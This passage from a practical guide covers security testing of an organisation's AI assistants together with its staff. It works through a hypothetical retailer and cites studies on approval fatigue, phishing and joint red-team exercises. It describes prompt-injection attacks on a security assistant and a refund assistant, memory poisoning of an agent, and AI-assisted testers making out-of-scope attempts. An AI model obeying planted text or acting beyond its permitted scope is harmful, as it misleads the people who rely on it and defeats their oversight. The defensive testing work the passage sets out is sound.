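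To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know why people interrupted and what they missed. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a poor approach (54%), and only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. This suggests that the extra interruptions mainly improve the work and do less for security. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already sent a file to a stranger.

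### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules seem like an obvious way to reduce fatigue, and Yan tested them on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

People who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model did not handle for them, and blocked 53.9%. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked only about 40%.

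The rules did little because 81% of them were "ask", which postponed the decision. Users approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

It isn't clear why they approved so many. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended. Anyone who chose "never" also didn't see the later requests, so those who did see them may have been more permissive. Of the 31 people asked about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. If the four who weren't asked had all refused, the rate would still have been 54%, against 32% among people who approved every action separately, so the missing refusals can't explain the whole gap. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel safe, much as the warnings in HAT-Lab reassured some of those who missed the attack.

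Some of these actions were harmless. Most people in every group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many travellers would welcome the call. A tester has to decide which requests people ought to refuse before counting approvals as failures.

### Conversations that users made public

Users also give information away without any agent asking. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that a Google search could find nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, some of them about health or personal relationships. The users had pressed "Share" to create a link and then ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable". The notice that the chat could appear in web searches was in smaller text underneath.

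OpenAI removed the option within a day or so of the report. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed out that users had to opt in, but conceded that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI also said it was working to remove the conversations from search results.

The default was safe because the box started unchecked. The label was the weak part, since someone sending a chat to a friend could easily take "discoverable" to mean that the friend could open it. Other users may have understood the box but forgotten what they had typed twenty messages earlier, which is closer to user error.

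When a default is misleading, users can publish material unintentionally just by using a button normally. In August 2025 Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. Without warning users, Grok's share button created pages that search engines could list. Reminding staff to read the labels would have helped some ChatGPT users, but it would not have helped Grok users because there was no label to read.

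### Confidential material in public assistants

Pasting text into an assistant puts a copy on another company's computers, even though it doesn't publish the text. In spring 2023 engineers at Samsung pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Samsung then barred staff from using such tools on company devices, partly because it couldn't retrieve or delete what they had sent.

An employee makes a mistake if they paste a customer list into a personal account despite a clear rule and a good approved tool. But the employer shares the blame if it offers no such tool, or if the approved tool lets its supplier train on chats unless someone finds the setting that prevents it. The tester should therefore check the account type and the supplier's terms before reading anyone's chats.

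Agents make this kind of disclosure easy to overlook. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant access if it was read-only, while 61.7% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data. These answers conflict whenever a folder contains a sensitive file. Read-only access keeps an agent from damaging the file but not from disclosing it, because an agent whose model runs on a supplier's servers sends what it reads there. A rule that lets an agent read freely may suit scientific logs but be wrong for the retailer's customer records.

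### Reviewing approvals and sharing

A reviewer can get most of the evidence from logs, settings and a test account:

| What to check | Where to look | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | Agent logs, per person per day | More than anyone could read in the time available |
| Share refused | The same logs, by type of action | Hundreds of approvals and no refusals, even for deletions |
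| Time spent | Delay between request and answer | One second for a command that takes ten to read |
| Scope of standing approvals | Settings files and account menus | Rules that cover any command, folder or recipient, or never expire |
| Sharing defaults | A harmless chat in a test account | Links that open without a login or that search engines may list |
| Pasted material | Supplier's terms; conversations with staff | Personal accounts; chats that the supplier may keep or train on |

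Suppose the retailer's two administrators answered 420 requests last week, refused three and took a median of 1.5 seconds. Those figures would be less worrying if every request had been to read the same log file, so the reviewer should sort the requests by type and look first at those that deleted something, sent data out or opened customer records. If the reviewer is still unsure after checking the logs, they can add a harmless request that plainly doesn't fit the task, under the same staff agreement as the noticing test.

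A poor result may be due more to the screen than to the administrators. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that oversight is left almost entirely to users, who have hardly any means of doing it. If the prompt showed only a cryptic command, the retailer should change the prompt before retraining anyone.

The reviewer also has to check that the settings work, and Michael and Roesner's procedure is a good model. Using a new account, the reviewer gives the agent access to one folder or mailbox and asks for the same small task under each setting. The "ask" setting should produce a question every time, and "block" should stop the task. The reviewer then revokes access and repeats the request in a new session and in an old one, which may still have the permission.

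## How to test people and technology in one exercise

The refund assistant, the staff accounts and the supervisors can each pass a separate test and still be vulnerable to an attack that combines them. An attacker might steal a service worker's password, use it to plant a false note in an order, and rely on the assistant to repeat the falsehood to a supervisor. Somebody has to try the whole sequence to learn whether it would work at the retailer.

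### What separate tests miss

A model test sends prompts to a model and scores the replies, often without considering who the user is. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people, most of them PhD students, who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Nineteen worked only on single prompts with single replies, although the interviewees stressed that harm can also build up over a conversation. Scoring only the text can also miss harm done through tools. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can answer politely while one of its tools sends data to a stranger.

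The available software also leaves people out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed 23 tools for red teaming (authorised testing in which a team plays the attacker). More than half of the 18 tools that could run tests themselves used an AI model to judge the results, and none had explicit support for human scoring.

Penetration testers look for ways to break in, so they can miss attacks that don't require a break-in. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that summarises alarms for security analysts and suggests how serious each one is. An attacker puts text on a web page that the assistant will later read, and the text causes it to rate a serious alarm as harmless. The analysts may then never look at the alarm, even though the attacker hasn't stolen a password or exploited a server.

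Tests that try to deceive staff, such as simulated phishing emails, usually end when someone clicks a link or types a password. They don't show what an attacker could do with that password or whether a colleague would notice.

Suppose the retailer runs all three tests. The assistant ignores instructions planted in customers' messages, the penetration testers find no way in, and only one of the 40 staff types a password into the fake login page. An attacker with that password could still write order notes, and nobody has tested whether the assistant is more likely to follow instructions in a note from staff than in a message from a customer.

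### Two proposals for joining the tests

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans and assumptions, and that AI companies have narrowed it to a search for flaws in models. They propose testing the model and the whole system together, using the findings from each to guide tests of the other. For example, if the system team learns that supervisors see only the assistant's summaries, the model team should concentrate on ways to distort those summaries.

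The system-level work covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. During design, it looks for ways users could come to rely too much on the system. During maintenance, it checks whether false alarms are hiding real ones, and at retirement it asks what will happen to the stored data. Legal and management staff can take part in much of this work, since many of the questions require no programming.

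Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their proposal. They concede that the exercise would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one run to the next. A retailer with two administrators could not carry out the full programme, but it could bring the people involved together to discuss the questions for each stage.

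Allahbakhsh and colleagues make a narrower proposal, which is easier to turn into a test. They would count an AI system as penetrated when an attacker can make it act against its purpose. To show this, a tester has to:

- write down the purpose as a specific objective before the test;
- state what the attacker can reach and do;
- show that a realistic action by the attacker changed behaviour that the model shapes;
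- show that the changed behaviour violated the objective.

A random mistake by the model therefore doesn't count, even if it causes harm. The tester first runs the task without the attack, then repeats the attack several times because the model's output may vary. The tester reports the number of attempts and successes, the model version, the system prompt, the documents the model read and its tools' permissions. If the attack changes the model's behaviour without violating the objective, the tester reports a susceptibility, not a penetration.

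Allahbakhsh and colleagues also treat human review as a control that can fail. Review is stronger when the reviewer has independent evidence, knows where the information came from, and has the time and authority to object. It is weaker when the decision rests mainly on the AI system's output, as it does for the retailer's supervisors. A tester shouldn't accept "a supervisor approves it" as a defence until someone has tried to get a false claim past a supervisor. Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the method with the security assistant but report no measured results, and they list testing human decisions under attack as an open research problem.

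Their definition can miss attacks that go through people. If a thief uses a supervisor's stolen password to approve a false refund, the theft defeats the retailer's purpose, but the assistant behaves normally throughout. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe ordinary break-ins as a special case of their definition, but its wording excludes this theft because it requires a change in behaviour that the model shapes. For a joint exercise, it is simpler to keep their rules of evidence and ask whether the attacker caused the chosen harm by any route.

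### Choosing a harm and writing the chain

The retailer should describe the harm precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it happened, for example "The retailer approves a £400 refund for an undamaged television" rather than "The assistant is unsafe".

The harm also determines what equipment the testers need. CSET compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars might give its testers lockpicks, while one that fears a persuasive visitor might give them personnel files. Lockpicks could spoil the second test by making the staff suspicious.

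The tester then uses the map to write a chain of steps that crosses between people and technology:

| Step | What happens in the exercise | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Email | All 40 staff receive a link to a false login page | The mail filter; a quick report from someone on the staff |
| 2. Login | The tester logs in from outside with a prepared account | A second login check; an alarm about an unknown device |
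| 3. Note | The tester adds false text to an invented order | Software that limits who can add notes |
| 4. Summary | The assistant reads the note and summarises the claim | The model, if it doesn't obey the note |
| 5. Approval | A supervisor decides on the refund | The supervisor, if she checks the photo |
| 6. Payment | A copy of the refund tool records a payment | A check by the finance department |

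The prepared account has the same rights as a service worker's, so the tester never needs anyone's real password. If nobody falls for the email, the chain ends at the first step and the other five go untested. The tester can record that result and use the prepared account to start again from the second step, on the assumption that a thief will get a password sooner or later. The report should then state that the team restarted the test and did not get from the email to the payment in one run.

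### Agreeing rules and stopping points

Written permission for a joint exercise has to cover behaviour as well as machines. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that it state whether the tester may plant prompts, alter documents, invent cases or trigger the agent's tools. For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends also recording whether the imagined attacker is an insider, which kinds of social engineering the tester may use, and what counts as success.

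The retailer might allow emails to work addresses but no messages to personal phones. It might ban threats, offers of money and invented family emergencies. The help desk belongs to another company, so the tester can't call its workers until that company also agrees.

The retailer can avoid paying out real money during the exercise by running the agent in what *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls shadow mode, where the agent works on real inputs but software blocks its actions. Invented orders are better than real ones for this chain because blocking a real refund would make a customer wait for it.

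The exercise should stop if a real customer's data appears, if a staff member becomes distressed, or if a real attack seems to have begun. One person at the retailer and one on the test team should each be able to stop it by telephone at any hour. Whoever handles security alarms also needs to be able to reach them, because that person might otherwise spend the night investigating the test as a real attack.

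Testers who use AI tools need firmer limits. *Beyond Automation* (2026) compared penetration testers working with and without a language model. Those with the model found more weaknesses and got further into the target, but they also made 505 attempts outside the permitted scope, compared with 8 by those without it. The median was 5.5 attempts per person with the model and none without. An AI agent working alone made 73 such attempts and found nothing inside the target network. The deployer should therefore block out-of-scope addresses in software rather than rely on testers or their AI tools to follow the rules.

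### Consent and deception

Staff who know when a test email will arrive won't treat it as they would a real one. Researchers who test phishing inside companies have therefore tended to give staff only general notice. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees knew that their company sent simulated phishing emails but not that a study was under way, and the researchers obtained a waiver of informed consent. Failing a test had no consequences for most participants, but one group had to take training after failing twice.

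General notice is weaker than consent because employees can hardly refuse to receive email at work. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) therefore asks whether a study is valuable enough to justify the deception and whether a controlled experiment could replace it. It also argues that deception is never justified if it would significantly harm bystanders.

The retailer can apply these conditions to each step of the chain. The email has to arrive during ordinary work for the test to be fair. The supervisors can make their decisions in a scheduled session on a copy of the approval screen, under the same staff agreement as the noticing test. This limits deception during live work to one email.

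The tester should also collect as little data as possible. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), the company did not record the passwords that employees typed into its false page or check whether they were correct. The tester needs to know only that someone typed something. The study was less careful in not debriefing participants afterwards. The paper acknowledges that such experiments can waste employees' time and create distrust.

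Making the deception more realistic isn't always worth the harm it causes. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) describes a hypothetical university that trains a language model on its staff's own emails to write more convincing test messages. A real attacker who had broken into a mailbox might do the same, but an employer that feeds private correspondence to a model to trick the people who wrote it harms them before anyone clicks. The retailer's tester can instead write a believable email from information any outsider could find.

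Someone other than the tester should approve the message. The large organisation in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* has a committee of trusted staff that meets before each simulated campaign, partly to reduce its psychological impact. At the retailer, a staff representative and a manager who knows the workload could reject, for example, a false redundancy notice or an email timed for the busiest day of the year.

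### Running the exercise and recording where it stopped

As in the noticing test, the tester compares the attack with an honest version of the same claim. The honest version comes first, and the attack adds only the planted text.

For each step, the record should show what the person or program received, what they did, and how long it took. It should also distinguish stopping the attack from detecting it. A supervisor who holds the claim because the television is out of stock has stopped the attack by luck, and the next false claim may get through. A service worker who reports the email has detected the attack, but her report doesn't stop it if nobody reads it until the next day.

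The person who caught the simulated attack may not be on the map. For example, a finance clerk might ask why three refunds went to the same bank account. The tester should find out what prompted the clerk's question, because the retailer may be relying on one person's memory to catch such attacks.

If the assistant produces a false summary, the tester should let the exercise continue to the supervisor instead of declaring success. A false summary that every supervisor rejects is a fault, but it hasn't caused the chosen harm. A summary that is accurate in every sentence can still cause that harm if it leaves out the one detail that would have made the supervisor hold the claim.

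### Debriefing and blame

Once the deception is no longer needed, the tester should debrief everyone who took part, as after the noticing test. The supervisor's account of her decision may be the most useful result. She might explain that she opens photos only for new customers because each photo takes 40 seconds to load.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend discussing blind spots and bad assumptions without blame, by asking what the organisation did or didn't do that could lead to a failure. This encourages staff to admit mistakes, but someone must still be responsible for fixing the slow approval screen. The retailer should also agree beforehand on a separate procedure for any actual theft the exercise uncovers.

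Leaving out names may not make the results anonymous. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* gave each employee a random identifier and linked it to details such as age, gender and department. In a company with only two administrators, "an administrator aged 50 to 60" could identify someone. The retailer should report results by step and leave any more detailed data with the outside tester, who deletes it on an agreed date.

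People can feel foolish even when nobody blames them. It may help to tell the whole staff how the attack worked, starting with the technical failures, such as the mail filter that let the message through. A worker who typed her password then learns that several other defences had failed.

### Strain on testers

The testers also need protection. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares the job of red teaming with that of content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. Red teamers may have to imagine themselves as harassers or traffickers and then read what the model produces. This can cause moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code.

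*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that employers should treat red teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. Both works mainly concern people who provoke models into producing harmful material, and Gillespie and colleagues say there is little direct research even on this group. A tester at the retailer would see much less disturbing material but might spend a week lying to people who are trying to help, which seems likely to cause some strain too.

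The usual protections for testers include warnings, breaks, contact with other testers and the right to refuse a task. Gillespie and colleagues note that a company's own employees may not feel free to refuse. They also criticise event organisers who concluded that nobody had needed help because nobody had used the on-call therapists. The retailer could hire an outsider to make the deceptive calls, so that no employee has to trick someone they work with.

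### Who should take part

A small team of specialists may miss failures that other people would notice. Gillespie and colleagues point out that social media companies first relied on their own engineers to judge harmful content and underestimated the harm to groups that few of those engineers belonged to. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and observation of three public events to study how organisers apply red teaming to generative AI. They found that organisers usually gather a group, give it access to a system, ask it to provoke bad behaviour, and then analyse the results. They want testers to examine the organisation behind the system as well. They also object that the public can test only finished systems and has no say in what companies build.

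Public exercises can attract many people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from late 2024. The first was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. In the second, the 30 highest scorers from the first tested office software in person at a security conference. The third covered nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such events bring in knowledge of local norms and help small companies that couldn't afford a red team. But the participants attacked models and applications, so the events don't show how well a crowd would test a company's staff or procedures.

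Wider participation can also make a test shallower. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) examined six exercises and found that crowds with limited time tended to choose risks where success came easily, which could leave harder risks untested. Specialists with more time explored their subjects more deeply. A crowd of 400 might find many ways to make the retailer's assistant rude but never attempt the six-step chain.

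The exercise may also be harder to repeat consistently. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the instructions given to human red teamers vary considerably, and that organisers often judge success only after the attack. If the retailer asks one group to "try to get a refund" and the next to "look for anything odd", a fall in the number of successes may reflect only the change in wording.

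These objections apply mainly to the attack itself. The retailer can invite a wide range of people to plan it, and should do so in paid hours, because service workers know which shortcuts everyone uses. Two or three specialists can then turn the best idea into a fixed script and run it the same way each time. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests a similar division of labour, with automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth. The American exercise followed an open round with one for a few people chosen because they were good at breaking a chatbot's rules, but they wouldn't necessarily be good at deceiving a help desk.

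### What the numbers can show

Suppose each of the retailer's 40 staff independently has a 2% chance of falling for the email and giving away a password. The chance that nobody does is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the attacker has about a 55% chance of getting at least one password.

The assumed 2% is realistic. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* tested four kinds of message, with roughly 1,500 emails each. Response rates ranged from 0.93% to 4.19% on the narrowest of its three measures. Messages about something timely got about twice the response rate of common ones when a person wrote them, and more than four times the rate when a language model did.

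Several reviewers can still miss most attacks. With the weakest warning in HAT-Lab, people noticed the attack in 8.6% of trials. If three independent reviewers each noticed attacks at that rate, the chance that at least one would notice a given attack would be 1 − 0.914³, or about 24%, so roughly three in four attacks would get past all of them.

Both calculations assume that people succeed or fail independently, but shared habits make that unlikely. If all three reviewers read the same summary and never open the photo, they will tend to miss the same attacks. If they always miss the same ones, the second and third reviewers add nothing, and the chance of catching the attack stays at 8.6%. Giving one reviewer the photo and another the customer's refund history would raise that chance more than adding a fourth person who reads the summary.

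Shared habits affect the email in a different way. Suppose nine messages in ten would fool only 0.5% of the staff, but the tenth arrives just as everyone is expecting a link to the new rota and fools 15.5%. The average rate is still 2%. The chance that a randomly chosen message fools at least one of the 40 staff drops to about 26%, but the rota message would probably fool about six people at once. Testing with a single ordinary message would not reveal this risk to the retailer.

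Lasting differences between people have the opposite effect. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) found that most repeat clicking on simulated phishing emails reflects stable differences between employees rather than habits formed by earlier clicks. If two of the retailer's staff each have a 30% chance of falling for a message and the other 38 each have a 0.5% chance, the average is again about 2%, but the chance that at least one person falls for it rises to about 60%.

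When everyone in a small group passes, that is also weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose 30 randomly chosen people from a large workforce all pass. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so by the usual 95% standard the result rules out only failure rates above roughly 10%. If the true rate were 2%, a group of 30 would produce no failures more often than not. To rule out rates above 2% by the same standard, 149 people would all have to pass.

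The retailer doesn't have 149 staff. Testing the same 40 people four times would give 160 results, but these would not be equivalent to results from 160 different people, for the reason *Breaking Bad Email Habits* gives. If everyone receives the same clumsy email, 30 passes may reflect the quality of the email more than the behaviour of the staff. Sending different messages on different days would be more informative but would also involve more deception.

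Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives a rough estimate for the whole chain. Suppose the attacker has a 55% chance of getting a password, the planted note distorts 9 summaries out of 20, and supervisors approve two thirds of the resulting false claims, as in the noticing test. A single claim then has about a 17% chance of succeeding, if no other defence stops it.

But the attacker needs to steal the password only once, and if it keeps working, they can submit more claims, each with about a 30% chance of success. With ten independent claims, at least one would succeed about 97% of the time. This would raise the overall chance of a successful attack to about 54%, almost the chance of getting the password. The true figure is probably lower, because later claims should do worse once supervisors become suspicious. Because an attacker can keep trying until the account is closed, the time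 between the first report and the closure belongs in the record.

### Published assessments that include people

Assessments from 2025 and 2026 that attack a deployed system together with its operators or users are hard to find, though companies may run them and keep the results private. HAT-Lab and the experiment with the security chatbot had people use a compromised assistant, but neither followed the attack through a real organisation's accounts and payments.

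The broadest published exercise, run by the US standards institute NIST (2025), combined model tests, red teaming and field tests, in which ordinary users try realistic tasks. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, which covered seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. For example, a television guide that had to avoid revealing plot endings represented systems that hold private or dangerous information.

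NIST published example risk scores for three of the applications, where 10 is the worst possible score:

| Application | Model test | Red teaming | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application got its worst score in a different kind of test, so using only one kind would have missed the worst result for two of the three. The scores combine experts' judgements with testers' own opinions, and NIST warns against comparing one application with another. In 111 of 741 initial decisions, the experts could not tell whether an application had broken its rules. More importantly for a joint exercise, nobody attacked the field testers, so the pilot doesn't show whether users would have noticed an attack.

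*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested supervision in manipulative conditions. The researchers chose the most robust agent from an earlier round so that the supervisors wouldn't just be correcting a weak one, an approach worth copying. But the supervisors watched recordings, and it is easier to skip part of a recording than to halt a live task that a manager is waiting for.

*VerificAgent* (2025) comes closer to testing technology and reviewers together. Its agent saves lessons from past tasks in a memory file and uses them later. In 60 trials, the researchers tried to get harmful lessons into the file, such as never asking permission before deleting old versions of files. Automated checks stopped 47, and human reviewers found and removed the other 13 during routine review.

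That is a good result for the combination, but 13 cases is a small sample. Even if the cases were independent and the reviewers missed none of them, the true miss rate could still be about 20%. The published examples were also fairly blatant. In one, the agent was told to run services with the highest possible privileges. A false lesson about which supplier to trust might have been harder to spot.

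## How to rank the findings, choose fixes and test again

By this stage the retailer will have more findings than its two administrators can fix in a month, so it has to decide which to fix first. Four things matter about each opening: its reach (how many accounts, customers or payments one success exposes), the effort an attack requires, the damage to each account or payment, and the chance that someone detects the attack early.

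All four can go into one estimate:

*expected yearly loss = serious attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success*

The effort an attack takes mainly affects how many people try it, since far more people will send a false claim than break into a supplier. Reach and damage together determine the loss from each successful attack. Detection limits how long the loss continues. A fraud that costs £2,000 a day costs £60,000 if nobody notices for 30 days, but £2,000 if someone notices after one.

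### Five openings at the retailer

These figures are invented, though a real retailer would have to guess at some of them too.

| Opening | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help desk gives a caller a supervisor's password | 4 | 10% | £5,000 a day for 10 days | £20,000 |
| Old website chat tool still has a token for all customer records | 0.1 | 90% | 50,000 customers at £4 each | £18,000 |
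| False order note leads a supervisor to approve a refund | 100 | 30% | One £400 refund | £12,000 |
| Nobody checks repeated refunds under £100 | 20 | 40% | Twelve refunds of £95 | £9,120 |
| Chat software can edit the system prompt | 0.5 | 20% | £2,000 a day for 30 days | £6,000 |

The 10% for the help desk is the hardest figure to defend. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten different fake emails to staff at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change in holiday policy fooled 30.8%. These results suggest that an attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's story, although they come from emails rather than telephone calls.

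The figure for supervisors is uncertain too. In the noticing test they approved 16 of 24 false claims, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 47% to 82%. Using 2% and 30% for the help desk and these two limits for the supervisors changes the order:

| Rank | If people seldom err | Best guess | If people often err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old token, £18,000 | Help desk, £20,000 | Help desk, £60,000 |
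| 2 | Small refunds, £9,120 | Old token, £18,000 | Old token, £18,000 |
| 3 | Order note, £8,400 | Order note, £12,000 | Order note, £14,800 |
| 4 | System prompt, £6,000 | Small refunds, £9,120 | Small refunds, £9,120 |
| 5 | Help desk, £4,000 | System prompt, £6,000 | System prompt, £6,000 |

The help desk moves from last place to first, while the old token never drops below second. The help desk comes first whenever more than 9% of calls succeed, so the retailer only needs to know whether the true rate is above 9%, not its exact value. If the help desk's workers refused 32 test calls in a row, the retailer could rule out a rate above 9% at the usual 95% confidence level, provided the calls were independent and as persuasive as a real attacker's.

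Fixing an opening may take less work than measuring it. Revoking the old token takes minutes, so the retailer should do that today whatever its rank. The averages also hide differences that matter to a small company, which could absorb £9,120 of petty fraud every year but might not survive one £200,000 loss. Some openings also give access to others. The false order note needs a staff login, which a caller might get from the help desk, so a fix at the help desk would lower the figures in two rows of the table.

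### Why software severity scores don't suit people

Many security teams rank findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. *From Description to Score* (2025) explains that CVSS measures a flaw's intrinsic severity, not its risk in a particular setting. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites criticism that companies nevertheless use the base score directly as a risk rating.

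CVSS reduces human behaviour to one number. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes version 3.1 as still the most widely used. That version calculates the ease of an attack by multiplying four factors. One is "user interaction", which is 0.85 if the attacker can act alone and 0.62 if someone else has to take part. For a flaw that anyone on the internet could easily use to take over a program, needing another person's help lowers the score from 9.8 to 8.8, whether 2% or 31% of people would help.

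The help desk has no CVSS score because CVSS rates flaws in components, and the weak point here is a conversation. A company can adjust a score to reflect how much it needs a system's data to stay secret, correct and available, but it can't record that a supervisor is on their eightieth claim of the day.

*The Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) proposes a separate scoring system for human weaknesses, partly because social engineering lacks a standard vocabulary. Common terms would help companies compare findings. But a fixed score for "falls for phishing" would have the same problem as CVSS, since the hospital's results varied so much between emails. OWASP has a draft scoring system for AI agents with ten factors that amplify risk. Its ten core risks include tool misuse and identity impersonation, but none of their headings refers to the people who approve an agent's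 actions.

CVSS remains useful for comparing software flaws. The retailer can use it to help estimate the chance that an attack on its chat software would succeed, then rank that finding with the others by expected loss.

### Removing the risky decision

The most dependable fix is usually to take the risky decision away from people, through a safer default or narrower access. The retailer can give its chat software read-only access to prompts and have the refund tool add up each customer's refunds for the month, and neither measure depends on staff being alert.

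In the Vercel break-in, the attacker got secrets that customers had not marked as sensitive, which suggests that a safer default would have helped. But we can't tell from a single case how much it would have reduced the losses.

Ho and colleagues suggest hardware security keys and password managers as a better investment than training, although they tested neither. A password manager fills in a password only when the website's address matches the one it has stored, so it leaves the box empty on a copy of the site. An employee who believes the fake page can still type the password by hand, so the protection is stronger if employees don't know their passwords.

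This kind of fix is the wrong choice when the decision needs judgement. If the refund tool rejected every claim above £100, nobody could fool the supervisors, but honest customers with larger claims would be refused too. Removing a decision can also remove a safeguard, as when a company ends approval fatigue by approving everything automatically. A ban can push staff towards tools that the company can't see.

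### Making the decision easier

Supervisors still have to judge large claims, so the retailer should put the customer's photo and original message beside the assistant's summary. The experiments on warnings support this sort of change, but people in HAT-Lab missed three quarters of the attacks even with the interrupting alert.

A company can also make the decision to report easier. *Phishing in Organizations* followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Their reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, the extra work was manageable, and employees kept reporting over long periods.

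A few reports can be enough to stop a phishing attack. In the university data behind *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, staff clicked on 12.5% of simulated phishing emails and reported 5.6%. If people acted independently at those rates, an email to all 40 of the retailer's service staff would almost certainly get at least one click, but it would also have about a 90% chance of being reported at least once. The outcome would then depend on whether somebody read the report and blocked the login page before the attacker used a stolen password.

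A better screen is the wrong fix if the supervisor has no independent evidence to display on it or too little time to look at it. It's also a poor choice where one mistake would be ruinous. For example, if a hurried employee's mistake could affect every customer's records, even a very clear warning shouldn't be the only safeguard.

### Training people

Ho and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on training because they had a control group. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. Employees in four of the groups who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the fifth saw only an error message.

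The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. Ho and colleagues estimate that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 14%. The effect is probably real, but it is small compared with the differences in click rate between emails. Training helped most with a message about a compromised account, which fooled 3.4% of the control group and about 1.1% of the trained groups. It made almost no difference with the holiday message, which fooled roughly 30% of every group.

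Suppose each of the retailer's 40 service staff has a 10% chance of clicking. Training that lowers this by 1.7 percentage points would prevent about two clicks for every three emails sent to the whole team. But the chance that at least one person clicks would fall only from about 99% to 97%, so training would do little against an attacker who needs only one password.

The hospital's annual course did no better. People who had taken it within the last month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. All staff had to take the course, so this comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit that everyone shared, but it gives no sign that repeating the course each year helps.

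More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than others who had been offered one. The exercise may have taught them something, but people who finish a voluntary exercise may also be more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues note that people who completed the plain training pages showed no such improvement, which counts somewhat against the idea that the more careful people finish the training. It doesn't rule that idea out, because an interactive exercise takes more effort to finish and so may attract a different sort of person.

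Other studies are, if anything, less encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* found that training people after they clicked made them no more resistant to phishing and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* attributes the benefit it found to regular reminders that phishing exists, not to the training's content. If so, a company could get most of the benefit from a short reminder.

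The design of the page people see after a mistake may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, after adjustment for lasting differences between people. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb and clearly asked people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the clues in the email slightly increased it. The university did not assign the pages at random, so these results are a reason to test a page before using it widely.

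Training also looks better when researchers measure what people know rather than what they do. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training. The average effect on attitudes, knowledge and other predictors of behaviour was 1.02 standard deviations. The effect on behaviour itself was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval is compatible with anything from no effect to a large one, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that current training clearly fails to change behaviour. A retailer should still be wary of treating quiz scores as proof that its training worked.

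Training is the right fix when people lack specific knowledge, such as how to stop the refund assistant or whom to call after a threat. It does not solve the problem when a supervisor has three minutes for an eight-minute check, or when a system fails as soon as one person in 40 makes a mistake.

### Who must act

The retailer can close all five openings without a better model. It can revoke the token, restrict the chat software, cap the refunds and redesign the approval screen. Its contract with the help desk can require workers to call a supervisor back on a number already on file before resetting her password. People still disagree about how much responsibility for AI security belongs to the company that built the model.

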